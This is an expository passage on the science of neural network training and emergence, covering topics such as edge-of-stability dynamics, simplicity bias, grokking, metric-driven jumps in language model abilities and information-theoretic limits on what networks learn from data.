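Gradient descent can become unstable if its steps are too large for the curvature of the loss. Take a single weight x with the loss ½ax², where a is the curvature. The slope is ax, so one step with learning rate η gives

x ← x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1. When the curvature a is positive, this means a < 2/η. Above that threshold, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it on the other side. Suppose a = 20 and x starts at 1. With η = 0.09, each step multiplies x by −0.8, and after ten steps x is about 0.11. With η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps x is about 6.2.

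When a network has many weights, the curvature of the loss differs by direction. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix H that also appears in influence functions. When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the weights start to oscillate in the direction of greatest curvature. One might therefore expect gradient descent to need a learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness below this threshold.

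Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then stays at or just above that value. In one run, they trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. After the sharpness passed 200, the oscillations grew for about 215 steps and the loss jumped. The loss then began falling again, unevenly, instead of growing without limit.

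They also lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near 300. This is a counterfactual test of the algorithm, because the new learning rate changed the limit while the data, the architecture and the weights at that moment stayed the same.

Cohen and colleagues trained eleven kinds of network on the same images. They also trained a transformer on text, small networks on an artificial curve, and networks without activation functions on random Gaussian data. In each case the sharpness rose to about 2/η, a threshold that does not depend on the data.

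The data do affect whether training reaches the edge of stability. Suppose a single path has weights u and v, an input of 1 and a right answer of y. At a perfect fit, uv = y and the sharpness is u² + v², which is at least 2y. If η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. With a right answer of 5, small and equal starting weights lead to a fit with a sharpness of 10, and training never comes near the edge. With a right answer of 15, every perfect fit has a sharpness of at least 30, so gradient descent can't settle on one. Cohen and colleagues also report less sharpening when the task is easy, and when the network is shallow or very wide.

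Sharpness rises greatly when standard networks train on all of CIFAR-10. In one network trained with almost infinitesimal steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay stable throughout, gradient descent would therefore have needed a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

The precise limit of 2/η applies when each step of gradient descent uses the whole training set. Developers almost always use small random batches instead. Sharpness then doesn't necessarily settle at a fixed value, but larger steps and smaller batches still tend to keep it lower. Cohen and colleagues said they didn't know why sharpness rises.

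Theorists have since reproduced the edge of stability in much simpler systems. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and proved why its final sharpness is close to 2/η. *On the Emergent Structures of Deep Neural Networks*, a University of Maryland dissertation, reports that a two-layer linear network trained on a single example shows all the essential behaviour. This suggests that the edge of stability doesn't require a rich data set or a large network. Theoretical work continues, for instance in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

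### A bias towards simple functions

The edge of stability limits which weights gradient descent can settle on, but it doesn't determine how the network will respond to a new input. Many different functions can fit the same training set, and the network's inductive bias helps determine which one it computes. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias in a case small enough to study in detail.

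Mingard and colleagues used networks that take seven binary digits as input and answer 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such lists. They measured the complexity K of a function by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list. A list that alternates 0101… compresses well, while a typical random list hardly compresses.

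First they set the weights at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function each network computed. A typical simple function appeared far more often than a typical complex one. The probability of a particular function with complexity K was roughly proportional to 2^(−K), while the number of functions with that complexity grows as about 2^K. A function with K = 40 is about a million times less likely than one with K = 20, but there are about a million times as many of them, so simple and complex functions are about equally likely as groups.

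A slightly weaker bias would make a large difference. If the probability were proportional to 2^(−0.8K), the group with K = 40 would be 16 times as likely as the group with K = 20. If two groups differed in complexity by 100, the more complex group would be about a million times as likely.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in networks with tanh activations by starting from larger random weights. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The strongly biased network made significantly fewer errors than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

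A formula from probability theory separates the contributions of the network and the data. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. After the network has fitted a training set S, the predicted probability is

P(f given S) = P(f)/P(S)

if f fits every example in S, and zero otherwise. P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. If three functions fit and their probabilities before training were 0.008, 0.001 and 0.001, they become 80%, 10% and 10%. The data rule out functions, and the architecture and starting weights determine the odds among the rest. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 randomly chosen examples, so with enough data even a strong preference for a wrong function loses out.

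Predictions from this formula closely matched the complexity of the functions that gradient-based training found. In this case, then, training mostly preserves a bias that exists before the network has seen any data. The bias is clearly independent of the data, but training doesn't produce it.

The bias towards simple functions helps only if the data have the right kind of structure. Averaged over all possible target functions, every learner performs equally badly. When Mingard and colleagues made the target function for handwritten digits more complex by corrupting 25% or 50% of the training labels, the more strongly biased networks lost some of their advantage. The bias also helps explain why a network that generalizes from real labels can still fit random ones, because it can represent complex functions when nothing simpler fits.

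These results don't explain everything about large models. Mingard and colleagues say that the learning algorithm can add biases, and that these probably account for much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4. They also say there is no consensus on the broader question of why such large networks generalise.

### Shared directions in the weights

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) is closer to de Jong and colleagues' claim because it concerns the weights themselves. It reports that networks with the same architecture tend to develop weights close to a small set of shared directions, largely regardless of their starting weights or training data.

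Suppose each network has three weights, so we can plot it as a point in a room. If the points for many networks lie near one flat sheet, two numbers roughly locate each network. Kaushik and colleagues look for such a sheet, or subspace, in each layer. They subtract an average from the weights and find the directions that account for most of the remaining variation, much as Maennel and colleagues do for images.

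The sample contains more than 1,200 models. The largest groups are about 500 vision transformers, which classify images, and 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model to adjust it to a new task without changing its original weights. The sample also includes 177 GPT-2 and 50 LLaMA models.

The researchers rebuilt five vision transformers using only 16 directions taken from the other models. Mean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%, but only from 94.4% to 94.1% for models that had helped to determine the directions. Language adapters performed far worse when rebuilt from the leftover directions instead.

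A shared origin could explain part of this. All 500 adapters modify the same Mistral model, and the LLaMA models are adapted versions of one original. If several models start with weights of 10 and 5 and further training changes each weight by about 0.1, their final weights will be similar whatever tasks they learned. Subtracting each weight's average across the models would remove this common starting point. Kaushik and colleagues' method also averages across different weights, however, and they acknowledge that this departs from their theory. An experimenter would have to vary both the starting weights and the data to test whether the similarity is independent of the data.

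Models trained from scratch provide better evidence, but there are far fewer of them. Kaushik and colleagues analysed nine image networks trained separately on different data sets. Networks rebuilt from the shared directions had a mean accuracy of 77.9% on tasks outside the sample, compared with 81.0% for the originals. By their own measure, these nine networks were poorly suited to estimating the directions. Photographs of any subject also contain edges and textures, and the first layer of an image network usually learns to detect edges, so the shared directions might reflect the common structure of images as well as the architecture. Networks trained on noise could help to separate the two.

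Kaushik and colleagues leave controlled experiments on individual factors to future work. Their mathematical analysis gives conditions for estimating a shared subspace accurately, but it doesn't imply that a small one exists. They compare only models with the same architecture, so "universal" doesn't mean that a vision transformer and a language model share directions.

Even if the directions are the same, the data determine each model's position along them. Kaushik and colleagues trained vision transformers on new tasks by adjusting about 10,000 of these positions instead of 86 million weights. Accuracy on a set of 100 everyday categories was 90.1%, compared with 92.8% for full training. On a set of flowers, it was 90.1% compared with 98.8%, which is about eight times as many errors. Some of what a network needs to distinguish flowers evidently lies outside the shared directions.

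### Constraints on learning and abilities

All of these regularities constrain how a network learns, but none is a new ability. Neural collapse arranges ten classes in the same way whether they are digits or animals. The threshold of 2/η is the same for a network that learns to predict text and one that fits an artificial curve. A preference for simple functions doesn't by itself determine which function a network learns, and shared directions don't determine which position suits a particular task.

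Such regularities can still be necessary for an ability. When Mingard and colleagues kept the training examples the same and weakened only the bias towards simple functions, the networks did worse on new inputs. The bias can also affect behaviour in ways nobody intended. For example, the photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand allow a network to tell the animals apart by the ground, and the bias makes this mistake likely if recognising the ground is the simpler rule.

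## Do abilities that appear suddenly with scale come from the data?

Abilities differ from the regularities in the weights, but language models have acquired some abilities in a way that also looks like emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Performance stays near random guessing up to a certain scale, then rises well above chance.

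This definition only compares models of different sizes. To test whether an ability depends on the data, researchers have to change the data, and several groups have done this in small models.

### Thresholds in model size

Many of the examples that Wei and colleagues collected involve few-shot prompting, in which a user puts a few solved examples before a question without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, from 2020, could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they had 13 billion weights. For four- and five-digit numbers, they needed 175 billion. On a test that mixed three-digit sums with two-digit products, GPT-3 improved sharply at 13 billion weights and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion, so the threshold depends on more than the task. Wei and colleagues note that better training data might lower it.

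When performance stays flat as models grow, people can also misjudge the cause. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings in context, even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later scored above chance on it at 540 billion weights, without the changes they had proposed.

In many model families, every size trains on the same number of examples. A jump in ability from one size to the next then shows that size matters, but it doesn't rule out a role for the data, because nobody varied them.

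### How a score can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. Under exact-match scoring, an answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If an answer has ten tokens and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the exact-match accuracy is p¹⁰.

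| Probability that a token is right | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Suppose a model gets each token right with independent probability p, and an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right. When p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, accuracy rises from 0.11 to 0.60. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because weaker models often score zero. A model with p = 0.5 gets half of all tokens right, but it has a 91% chance of getting none of 100 questions right.

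Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. As the models grew, exact-match accuracy jumped, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% were measured by either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives one point if the model ranks the right option highest and zero otherwise. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

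Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved even among small models that scored close to chance.

### What the metric argument leaves open

A smoother score isn't always a better measure of an ability. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) points out that counting wrong digits ignores their place value. If the right answer is 21, then 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, but 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that an all-or-nothing score often matters more in practice, since a model that can almost do a task may be of little use. It also notes that Schaeffer and colleagues devised their smoother scores after others had found the jumps, which is easier than predicting a jump in advance.

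Some jumps also remain when researchers change how they score performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots performance on two collections of exam questions against the loss in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all start to improve only once the loss falls below a certain value. The last two are continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain these jumps.

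The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on one metric and rises smoothly on another. By the physicists' criteria, the shape of the curve doesn't decide this. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". But a smooth curve can't show that a network has no new large-scale organisation.

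In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) define emergence as a network's behaviour in the limit of infinite data, size and training steps, which doesn't require a sudden jump. They conclude that this limit exists for architectures like GPT-2's but not for those like GPT-1's. Emergence in this sense therefore depends on the architecture, but this doesn't explain why an ability appears at one particular size.

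The metric argument explains how a gradual rise in p can look like a jump, but not why p rises, so it also leaves open whether the ability comes from the training data.

### Removing what an ability needs from the data

Large models offer some indirect evidence that the data matter. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same pretraining loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. If the training data differ, models with the same loss may have different abilities.

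More direct tests concern in-context learning, which is a model's use of information in the prompt without any change to its weights. In-context learning matters especially in this debate because, as Havlík reports, Lu and colleagues attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of it, memory and knowledge of language.

In 2022, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels. When characters tended to recur in bursts and the training set contained many rare ones, the networks learned to find an unfamiliar character's label in the sequence. When characters were spread evenly, the networks relied on labels stored in their weights. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, did not acquire the ability from the same data, so the ability required both the right data and the right architecture.

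In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied a simpler form of in-context learning by removing one ingredient at a time. If a text contains the invented name "Zorb Kettle" and later the word "Zorb" again, a model with an induction head predicts "Kettle". A head is a part of a transformer that lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions. In the first layer, a previous-token head marks each word with the word before it, so "Kettle" is marked as preceded by "Zorb". When "Zorb" appears again, the induction head in the second layer finds the word with that mark and copies it. The mechanism therefore needs two layers.

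Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language and tested them on repeated random sequences. Howe counted a model as having the ability if repetition improved its predictions by at least 2 nats, roughly a sevenfold increase in the probability of the right token.

| Networks | Layers | Repetition in the training data | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | Yes | Appeared in all 30, after 5,650 to 7,400 steps |
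| 10 | 2 | No | Never appeared |
| 5 | 1 | Yes | Never appeared |

The 30 successful runs differed only in their random seed, which changed the timing but not the outcome. The ability also appeared when Howe replaced the artificial language with one that had different word statistics. It therefore depends on repetition, a general feature of the data, much more than on which words repeat. Howe's measurements of the heads showed that a new internal organisation accompanied the jump in performance.

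The previous-token head, which is half of the mechanism, could also form for another reason. In a different language, the word before the current one helped to predict the next word even without repetition. With that language, the head formed in all ten networks that Howe had prevented from acquiring the full ability.

### A threshold in the data

Lubana and colleagues trained a transformer on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words go together. For example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. The standard version had 900 entities, such as "man", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall", divided into ten classes. The network saw new sentences at every training step and learned to write sentences freely, unscramble them and build them from given words.

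The network began to write grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. After about 1,000, its success at matching subjects, verbs and objects rose suddenly from almost zero to almost 100%. Unscrambling and sentence building improved sharply soon afterwards. Lubana and colleagues treat grammatical correctness and correct matching as order parameters, because these general skills account for the jumps on narrower tasks. Both measure the network's output, but the researchers also found that the attention heads changed rapidly as grammar improved and came to reflect sentence structure, which is some evidence of internal reorganisation.

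Matching entities with descriptive properties took longer. Suppose the training sentences mention a walking man, a stoic man and a walking lawyer, but never a stoic lawyer. A learner can still connect "lawyer" to "stoic" through "walking" and "man". If only telephones ring, no such chain leads from "lawyer" to "ringing". With few sentences, the words form many small clusters. As the learner sees more sentences, the clusters merge, and at some point most words in a class belong to one large cluster.

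Physicists call this percolation. For E entities and K properties joined at random, the large cluster appears after about √(EK) different pairs. A class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties needs only about 400 of its 162,000 possible pairs. Lubana and colleagues therefore predicted that the number of training steps before the transition would grow with the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should double the number of steps.

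Their experiments agreed with this prediction for matching descriptive properties. The comparison tests how the transition moves, not the exact number of pairs at which it occurs. The network reached about 30–35% on this measure, while memorising pairs could have given it at most 20%. For unscrambling descriptive sentences, the number of steps grew with K to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties would multiply it by eight. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this.

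In this model, the threshold is in the data. The sentences determine which words have a chain between them, and the network only has to learn to follow the chains. This closely fits what Krakauer and colleagues call knowledge-in emergence, in which a system extracts order from a complex environment. Such emergence depends on the data, even though performance rises suddenly.

### Changing only the seed

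In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They did 200 training runs for each network size, changing only the random seed. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded on the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

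Chance differences between training runs can produce a jump even when the effect of size is gradual. Suppose every run scores either 0% or 90%, and the chance of scoring 90% at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises steadily through 9%, 27%, 45%, 63% and 81%. But someone who trains only one model of each size has about a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 90%, and a 41% chance of seeing the score fall at least once as the models grow. Researchers usually train only one large model of each size, so they can't tell whether an ability appears at a fixed size or gradually becomes more likely as models grow.

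Size still sets a limit. No one-layer network could add the longer numbers, however wide it was. Successful runs first appeared at three layers in one series of experiments and at two attention heads per layer in another, at sizes well below those where most runs succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights. They randomised part of its last layers 80 times and trained each version further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions. When the questions made up 5% of the data, most versions scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, some still scored close to zero, while others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all the versions scored around 25% or higher. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so much of this jump comes from learning to name an option at all. A model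 three times as large had no group of versions scoring close to zero at 10%.

The data therefore changes the odds of success, while the seed determines whether a particular run succeeds. Loss on ordinary text did not split into groups in the same way, so runs with similar overall loss can differ in a specific ability. This is an exception to the rule reported by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, at least for small models near a threshold.

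Seeds matter most when the training data fit more than one rule. In another experiment, transformers learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The examples fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and a wrong one, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules give different results for a sentence like "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move". When 10% of the other training sentences had a structure that favours the correct rule, some networks followed it at least 80% of the time and others never did. Even when all the other sentences favoured it, some networks still adopted the wrong rule. Zhao and colleagues measured the networks' answers and loss, not their internal circuits, so the split suggests but doesn't show that the two groups are organised differently inside.

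### Grokking

A network's performance can also jump while its training data stay the same. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks trained on arithmetic puzzles first memorised their examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, their accuracy on new examples rose rapidly to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. It differs from the jumps that Lubana and colleagues studied, because they rarely trained their network on the same sentence twice.

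Many of these puzzles use modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Each hour is a 30° turn, so adding 9 and 5 means turning 270° and then another 150°. The total is 420°, which ends 60° past the top, at 2 o'clock. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer had learned to add numbers modulo 113 in a similar way. It represented numbers as positions on circles and combined them with trigonometric identities. This is strong evidence of a new internal organisation, because the researchers could describe what the network computed without listing its weights.

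The network developed the circular method gradually, starting well before its accuracy on new examples rose. For a time it also kept the memorised answers, which weight decay then helped to remove. The test score therefore rose suddenly without an equally sudden change inside the network.

Nobody adds examples during grokking, so new data can't explain its timing. Howe reports that changes to the training algorithm, including some that hold the overall size of the weights fixed, shift the transition by a factor of up to about 100. But the rule the network finally learns is in its examples. If someone shuffled the answers to the sums, the network could at most memorise them, as in the experiments with random labels.

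*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes a theory by Rubin and colleagues that treats grokking as a first-order phase transition, like boiling. In this theory, memorising and generalising correspond to two valleys, like those in the free energy of the cold magnet, and one becomes deeper than the other as training conditions change.

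### Letters into words

Hong and Hong looked for a transition in ordinary language by training a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict the next character in a collection of Shakespeare's text. During training, they counted correct and incorrect words in its output and tracked average word length and the variety of words. They report that these measures changed together at an early point in training, when the model began producing real words instead of strings of letters, although the loss curves showed no transition there.

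Their order parameter is word-level coherence. They say their measures answer Schaeffer and colleagues because the measures are continuous. But a word is correct only if all its letters are, so a count of correct words has the same problem as exact match. If each letter of a five-letter word is right with probability p, the word is right with probability p⁵, which rises from 0.08 at p = 0.6 to 0.59 at p = 0.9. A smooth improvement in predicting letters could therefore look like a sudden transition in the number of correct words.

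All of these measures also come from the text that the network produces, so they show that its output changed but not that its internal organisation did. The words in that output depend on the training data, since a network trained on French plays would produce French words.

### How well can researchers forecast a jump?

Developers can forecast a model's overall loss better than its individual abilities. They train small models, fit a curve called a scaling law to the models' losses, and extend it to larger sizes. Lourie and colleagues fitted such laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them at 268 million. They had to try about 256 combinations of training settings to get an accurate law, and couldn't estimate one reliably with 16 or fewer. Even with good settings, small errors build up as the curve extends to larger models.

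Lourie and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of individual tasks scale reliably. Relating abilities to loss instead of size helps, but it doesn't let us predict which abilities will appear at a given loss.

Howe made a narrower forecast, of when induction appears within a single training run. The warning sign is the previous-token head, which forms first. Across the 30 networks with different seeds, when this head formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which they acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The warning typically came 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of the training run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well, but its warning typically came only 50 steps ahead, when the jump was already under way.

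The 975-step gap changed when Howe changed the learning rate or the batch size, but it stayed roughly proportional to the step at which the warning came. Across 80 runs, the ability typically appeared at about 1.19 times that step. For a warning at step 5,000, for example, the forecast is about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe fixed this range before training five new networks with a different learning rate, and all five acquired the ability within it.

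False alarms are harder to rule out. In the language where the previous-token head had another use, it gave a false alarm in all ten networks that could not learn the ability. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early improvement in the network's predictions. Detecting them required networks that Howe had deliberately prevented from learning the ability, which developers of the largest models don't usually train.

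Published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, give some support at a larger scale. In three families of language models with up to about a billion weights, the previous-token head formed before the ability appeared. But all five Pythia models that Howe examined acquired the ability at about the same point, after roughly 2.1 billion tokens of text, so they can't be used to test whether the method predicts differences between individual runs.

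The method covers one ability with a known internal precursor, and Howe does not claim that it works for the most advanced models. Researchers know of no such precursor for most abilities that could be dangerous, and they would have to name an ability before they could look for its precursor.

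## Can a network do what nothing in its data shows?

Lubana and colleagues' network learned to match words that had never appeared together in a sentence, but only after other sentences had connected them. This result might suggest that networks can rearrange what their data contain but can't go beyond it. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, seems to support that conclusion.

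### What computation cannot add

The mutual information I(X; D) measures, in bits, how much knowing D reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be the source of the training data, D the data and Z the trained network. If D is the only thing in training that carries information about X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. We can split the information that D and Z jointly carry about X in two ways:

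I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The bar means "given", so I(X; Z | D) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows D. It is zero because the network learned about X only through D. The last term can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; D).

For example, suppose the source is a whole number from 1 to 8, with each equally likely, so specifying it takes 3 bits. The data show only that the number is above 4, which is 1 bit. A network trained on these data might output 6, although 6 appears nowhere in them. That guess would be right only one time in four, and neither more training on the same data nor more randomness would improve the odds. The inequality therefore limits how much information the network can contain about the source, but not which outputs it can produce.

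It does rule out a model learning more about the world by training only on its own output. For example, Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on its own judgements of whether chatbot responses met certain standards, which it had to infer. The responses stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer in each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them.

An outside signal S, such as a program that checks proofs, changes the limit. If Z₁ is the network before a round of training and Z₂ is the network after it, then

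I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁) + I(X; S | Z₁)

In the eight-number example, an outside answer to "Is it above 6?" would add 1 bit. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) similarly argue that models can now produce proposals with very little compute, but that improvement requires something outside the model to reject bad ones. They also point out that the inequality only sets an upper limit. Two methods with the same data and limited computing power can differ greatly in how much of the available information they extract.

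### Learners with limited computing power

The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97. By the usual measures, the factors add no information to the number, yet anyone who needs them still has to calculate them. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that classical information theory leaves out this work because it assumes unlimited computing power. They propose epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

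The definition considers every program that assigns probabilities to possible data sets and runs within a time limit T. The best program, P*, has the smallest value of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where X now stands for the data. The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of further bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The epiplexity is the length of P*, and the second term for P* measures what still looks random.

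Suppose one program is 100 bits long and leaves 900 bits to record, while another is 300 bits long and leaves 500. The second has the smaller total, so the epiplexity is 300 bits. If the second program exceeds the time limit, the epiplexity is 100 bits. The same data can therefore contain different amounts of structure for different learners.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the rule. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained transformers to predict the last row from the first.

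| Rule | Behaviour of the cells | Progress in training | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Fast, then complete | Low |
| 30 | Apparently random | None | Low |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Slow and continuing | High |

The three rules are equally short and take the same computation to run, but only rule 54 gives a network much to learn. With enough time, a learner could apply the rule 48 times. A network without that time has to learn about larger patterns that move and collide, which aren't described in the rule. Finzi and colleagues also trained networks to work through the intermediate rows. Above a certain amount of computation, this method suddenly became better and the epiplexity dropped, probably because the networks had learned the simple rule.

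A second experiment shows that a network can learn a method that wasn't used to generate its data. A program generated sequences of eight symbols by reading the probability of each next symbol from a table. The networks saw only part of the table. They learned to use the visible probabilities and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, which the program never had to do because it had the whole table.

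This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because epiplexity is a different quantity from mutual information. The data still matters, since replacing rule 54 with rule 15 removes most of the structure. In Krakauer and colleagues' terms, the moving patterns are knowledge-out emergence in the automaton, and the network then takes them in from outside. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't mean the structure is useful for any particular task.

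### Combining skills

Suppose that language tasks draw on 1,000 basic skills. The number of different sets of five is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996)/120 ≈ 8 × 10¹²

A training text of ten trillion tokens contains 100 billion passages of 100 tokens each. Even if every passage used a different set of five skills from a list of 1,000, the text would cover only about 1.2% of the possible sets. A model that can handle most of these sets must therefore handle many that never appeared in its training text.

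Counting doesn't show that any model can do this. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect it. The paper uses a simple statistical framework to relate a model's loss to its competence at basic skills. In this framework, the scaling laws imply that competence at combinations of skills appears at much the same scale as competence at the skills themselves. The paper assumes the scaling laws and doesn't analyse gradient descent, so it leaves open how a network combines skills.

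In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could combine facts, using made-up ones divided among simulated experts. One expert might know which country a person was born in, and another might know that country's capital, but neither could name the capital of the person's country of birth. They trained a model with a billion weights on six million paragraphs of single facts, plus up to 80,000 sentences that each combined two facts known to the same expert.

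The model recalled single facts almost perfectly. When a question required facts from two experts, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names and relations occur together. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step, such as the country, before answering.

The novel answers depended on the training text for the two facts and for examples of how to combine facts. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of these examples, so a network trained without them would probably have lacked most of the ability. The 2024 paper *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* includes a similar condition in a mathematical model, where a learner can combine two skills only if enough texts link them through different pairs of concepts.

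Abreu and colleagues suggest that the network's bias towards simple solutions also contributes, because once there are many combined facts, learning to chain two facts is simpler than memorising every combination.

### Averaging out errors

A network that imitates people can outperform all of them. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, and others on games with limits of 1300 and 1500. The training data listed the moves and results, but not the players' ratings, the rules or a picture of the board. The networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score roughly 95% against them.

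The improvement depended on how the networks chose their moves. A setting called the temperature, τ, replaces each move's probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/τ). At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and at very low temperatures the network almost always picks the most likely move. If three moves have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first rises to 0.90 at τ = 0.1. The networks reached 1500 at τ = 0.001.

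Suppose every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six other moves at random. A network that imitates them perfectly also finds the best move 40% of the time. If it always plays their most common move instead, it finds the best move every time. But if the players all made the same mistake the other 60% of the time, that mistake would be their most common move, and the network would never find the best one.

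Zhang and colleagues prove that perfect imitation at a temperature of τ = 1 can't beat the best player in the data if all players are equally represented in every position. For the network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that a strong chess program ranked best from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per move, with much larger gains in a few positions.

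The network limited to 1500 didn't surpass the players in its data. Zhang and colleagues think those players' moves were too similar, and they did find less variety in that data set. But raising the limit also changed the players' average strength, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

Abreu and colleagues varied the number of experts directly. With 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, their model answered over 80% of questions correctly. In another experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, and the model still became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

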